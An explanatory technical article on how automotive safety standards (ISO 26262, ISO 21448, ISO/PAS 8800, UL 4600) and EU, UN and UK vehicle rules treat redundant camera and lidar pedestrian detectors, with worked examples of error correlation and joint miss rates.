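A developer who wants credit for a second perception channel has to show an assessor why the two channels would not fail together. The car industry's main rules for this are in ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018). The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems (Richter, Puig Walz et al., *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, 2023).

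### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, each safety requirement has an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. The hazard's ratings for severity, exposure and controllability determine the level. Level D requires the most rigorous development, while QM ("quality management") means a company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Instead of building one element to a high level, a developer may assign the requirement to two elements at lower levels. Each element must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

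| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels in every split add up to the original level. This makes the table easy to remember, but the addition isn't a probability calculation.

Suppose "brake for a pedestrian in the car's path" is a level D requirement, and a developer splits it between a camera channel and a lidar channel, each at level B. The developer can then use level B methods within each channel but must still integrate the channels at level D. The target for random hardware failures, fewer than one in 100 million hours, still applies to the two channels combined.

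If each channel's hardware fails once in a million hours, both channels will fail independently in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 50 million hours, they will fail together twice as often as the target allows.

Good figures for such calculations are scarce. Richter and colleagues point out that an earlier fault-tree analysis of autonomous vehicles used a radar failure probability from a 1954 publication, and camera and lidar figures described as arbitrary in the source they came from. Their replacement for the camera and lidar figures is also flawed, because it treats a pedestrian detector's 99.16% accuracy over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds, as a 99.16% chance of running for 267 seconds without failing. That gives about 0.11 failures per hour. But if 0.84% of the frames were wrong, the detector made about 67 errors in those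 267 seconds, or about 900 per hour.

### Dependent-failure analysis for two networks

ISO 26262 requires a dependent-failure analysis for every split, to find causes such as a shared power supply. The analysis covers both common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes the other to fail. For each plausible cause, the developer must either show that it can't make both channels fail or add a measure that prevents or controls it. The analysis is mostly qualitative, and the standard doesn't require a beta factor.

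The first column of this table follows the kinds of link that ISO 26262 lists. The other two columns apply them to a pair of pedestrian detectors.

| Link | Example | Evidence a developer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | One power supply or processor | Separate hardware, and tests that disable one channel |
| Shared input | One clock or calibration procedure | Separate sources, or a check against a third source |
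| Shared environment | Heat, spray or fog | Joint miss rates in each condition |
| Identical parts | The same network design or starting weights | Different designs, with a measurement of the effect |
| Shared development | The same recordings, labels or labelling instructions | Records that trace each network's data to its origin |

Evidence about shared development is the hardest to interpret. Records might show that 40% of the labelled pedestrians appear in both training sets, but not how many joint misses this overlap causes. Removing the overlap may still leave correlated errors. In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, networks trained on separate sets of letters had an error correlation of almost 0.6. Separately trained networks can also miss the same pedestrians because those pedestrians are hard to detect, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. A dependent-failure analysis lists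 shared causes so that engineers can remove them, but engineers can't control which pedestrians a vehicle encounters.

The developer therefore also needs to run both networks on the same new recordings. Suppose each network misses 100 of 100,000 pedestrians. If their errors are independent, they should share about 0.1 misses on average. If they share 10, the error correlation is about 0.1 and the claim of independence is clearly false. If they share none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 joint misses per 100,000 at 95% confidence, which is 30 times the rate under independence. ISO 26262 sets no threshold for deciding whether such a result is sufficient.

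It's also unclear what building a network to level B would involve. Torc cites earlier work by Salay and colleagues, who found that the standard's software development rules have gaps when the software is a trained model.

A split into D and QM is easier to defend. A conventional program must then meet the whole safety requirement without relying on the network, for instance by braking whenever the lidar measures a solid object ahead. The developer still has to show that the network can't interfere with this program. The drawback is that the car would brake unnecessarily more often, because a simple rule would treat an empty cardboard box the same as a child.

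### Errors without a fault under ISO 21448

A dependent-failure analysis under ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. If both detectors work as built but miss the same pedestrian, ISO 21448 (2022), known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), applies instead. A functional insufficiency is single-point if it can lead to hazardous behaviour by itself once a triggering condition exposes it. It is multiple-point if it can do so only together with insufficiencies in other components, for example if the car fails to brake only when both detectors miss the pedestrian.

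To work backwards from the hazardous behaviour, analysts can use a cause tree. It resembles a fault tree but has insufficiencies and triggering conditions at its foot instead of breakdowns. For two detectors that both struggle in heavy spray, the tree gives

both miss = (camera insufficiency · spray) · (lidar insufficiency · spray)

= camera insufficiency · lidar insufficiency · spray

Spray appears only once after simplification, as the stuck gauge did in the gasoline tank's equation. An insufficiency is a permanent property of the design, so it has no failure rate. Spray, like dense traffic, usually makes a miss more likely but not certain, so the tree needs conditional probabilities from tests.

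ISO 21448 has no counterpart to the table of permitted splits. Developers choose an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derive a validation target from it, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour. They must also search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, and keep searching once the cars are in service.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. It covers an AI component from its requirements and data through training and testing to monitoring on the road, and it requires an argument that the component is safe enough. Torc considers that this specification, ISO 21448 and the American standard UL 4600 all recognise the need to make machine learning safe but don't prescribe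 specific techniques for the whole training process. Torc is promoting its own technique, but its criticism seems fair on shared errors.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that links claims about the vehicle's safety to evidence. Torc lists acceptable training and testing data, and robustness to variation in that data, among the standard's points on machine learning. Developers can choose their methods but have to justify them.

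In a safety case, the developer would have to support the claim that failures are independent, rather than assume it when multiplying their probabilities. The developer might claim that both detectors miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million encounters, and support this with data records and joint tests. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in service. If a third sensor or a later review of recordings reveals 100 joint misses in 50 million encounters, the rate is at least two in a million. The claim is then false, and the developer has to revise the argument even if nobody has been hurt.

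### Civil aviation's rules

Aviation splits requirements in a similar way. Under the industry guideline ARP4754, engineers can develop two independent elements to assurance level B instead of one to level A, the strictest, when only their joint failure would be catastrophic. The guideline distinguishes two kinds of independence: the elements can perform different functions, which makes the same mistake unlikely to appear in both sets of requirements, or they can be developed separately, which makes shared mistakes in building them unlikely.

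Developers specify a network's task largely through examples, so a wrong labelling rule acts as a mistake in the requirements. Two networks trained on the same labels can share that mistake, and giving them to separate teams would not remove it.

Aviation fault trees rely on rigorous development for conventional software instead of assigning it a failure probability, but Pai expects regulators to require both a level of rigour and a probability target for learned components. The aviation industry was still drafting its machine-learning guidelines in 2025, when Pai's sign-detector example appeared. Some regulatory publications had proposed linking probability targets to a network's measured performance, without explaining how to derive one from the other.

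### Torc's failure analysis of the training process

Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, wrote its ML FMEA with an engineer from the testing firm TÜV Rheinland and offers it as a way to show rigour in training. It is the company's own proposal, not an accepted standard. The method divides training into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from deployed models. For each step, a template lists possible failures, their causes and known remedies. Engineers rate each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

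Torc doesn't discuss causes shared by several models, but an analyst could complete one template for each network and look for causes that appear in both. For example, delays in data collection might leave both networks without winter recordings, or one cleaning program might discard images of partly hidden pedestrians from both training sets. The template also includes a warning against validating a model on a test set that depends on its training data. In a joint test, two networks trained on the test pedestrians will seem to share fewer misses than they would on the road.

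The priority numbers can be misleading if engineers rate each network separately. Suppose a faulty labelling rule scores 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 4 for detection in both templates, which multiply to 72. A software bug that affects only one network scores 6, 5 and 4, which multiply to 120. Engineers would then address the bug first, although the labelling rule could make both channels fail. A shared cause therefore needs its own entry, with a severity rating for the loss of both networks.

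Some of Torc's remedies also don't fit the failures they're paired with. For instance, the remedy for poorly chosen input features is to document how the data were transformed, which helps engineers trace a problem but doesn't improve the features. The 2025 paper doesn't apply the method to a project to show whether it finds problems that developers would otherwise miss. Torc left this to a later publication.

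### Laws and international rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026, UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the vendor AUTOCRYPT, participating countries recognise each other's approvals under UN Regulation 185, while countries have to write the global technical regulation into their own law.

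Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect, at the earliest at the end of January 2027.

| Text | Binding? | Numerical risk target? | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | For random hardware failures, not for software | The developer analyses the effects of the change and repeats the affected work |
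| ISO 21448 | No | The developer sets the criterion | The developer re-evaluates the affected risks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | No fixed figure | The developer renews the affected parts of the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | No | No fixed figure | The developer updates the safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an indication | The manufacturer follows UN rules on software updates |
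| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet | No single figure | The manufacturer continues monitoring and reporting |
| UN global technical regulation | Only through national law | No single figure | The manufacturer continues monitoring and reporting |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes | No figure, but a comparison with careful and competent human drivers | The responsible company ensures that the vehicle still meets the legal test |

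The voluntary standards have some indirect legal force in the EU because assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and in the specification that preceded ISO 21448. Manufacturers must analyse their system both from hazards down to the design and from the design up to hazards. They may use fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, STPA or a similar method.

The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour appears in a footnote, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with human driving. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years to cover those hours.

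A manufacturer that relies on a backup or a different type of system has to explain how the car switches over, how much redundancy it has and what checks are built in. The authority then tests the design by simulating a fault in an individual unit. This can show that the lidar channel takes over when the camera fails, but not how often both channels miss the same pedestrian, because in that case neither unit has a fault.

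The EU's rule on what a car does after a collision might not have prevented the dragging in the Cruise crash. Under the rule, the system must aim to come to a stable stop that reduces risk, and may resume normal driving only after its own checks or an operator confirm that this is safe. But pulling over can be a way of reaching that stop, and the robotaxi's checks would have relied on the same wrong judgement of where it had been hit.

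The EU regulation treats changes to sensors and networks differently. A manufacturer must report a change to a sensor or its installation, and the authority reassesses it. A retrained network falls under UN Regulation 156, which requires the manufacturer to determine whether a software update affects the approval. If a system continues to learn in service, the manufacturer must document how it processes the data. Torc advises against such learning, because the model could change after its last test.

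In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking and was a step toward selling it without the usual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. Their operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the parking area. This requirement directly addresses the problem of a causal structure that changes after approval, but it covers only the surroundings, not the network.

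The UN texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records from the negotiations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, also finds no single performance figure. This gives manufacturers room to present a joint-failure analysis but leaves much to each assessor's judgement. A guidance document on safety cases was still in draft in 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that it will add no obligations.

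In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. Neither process requires a calculated collision probability or a new fault tree before each software release. The UN's global technical regulation would introduce a safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to a Federal Register notice, but only if the United States adopts it into its own rules. China has gone further towards fixed requirements, with a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

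### No accepted measure of error correlation

None of these standards and laws specifies how to measure the error correlation between two networks, or how much correlation is acceptable. A single limit on the coefficient would be a poor choice. Suppose each of two detectors misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog, and their errors are independent within each kind of weather. The results then depend on how much fog the test includes:

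| Share of encounters in fog | Error correlation over all encounters | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1 in 1,000 |

The danger grows tenfold between the last two rows, while the correlation less than doubles. A developer could also truthfully report a correlation of zero within each kind of weather. The joint miss rate is more informative if the developer reports it for each condition, with a margin for sampling error and the expected share of driving in that condition. A standard would also have to specify whether a miss means one missed frame or a series of them long enough to prevent braking.

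A joint miss rate applies only to the pair of network versions it was measured on. If a developer retrains the lidar network, the camera network's miss rate stays the same, but the two networks may now miss more of the same pedestrians. If the unchanged camera network missed 100 of 100,000 pedestrians in existing recordings, the developer only has to check whether the new lidar network detects those 100, because any joint miss must be among them.
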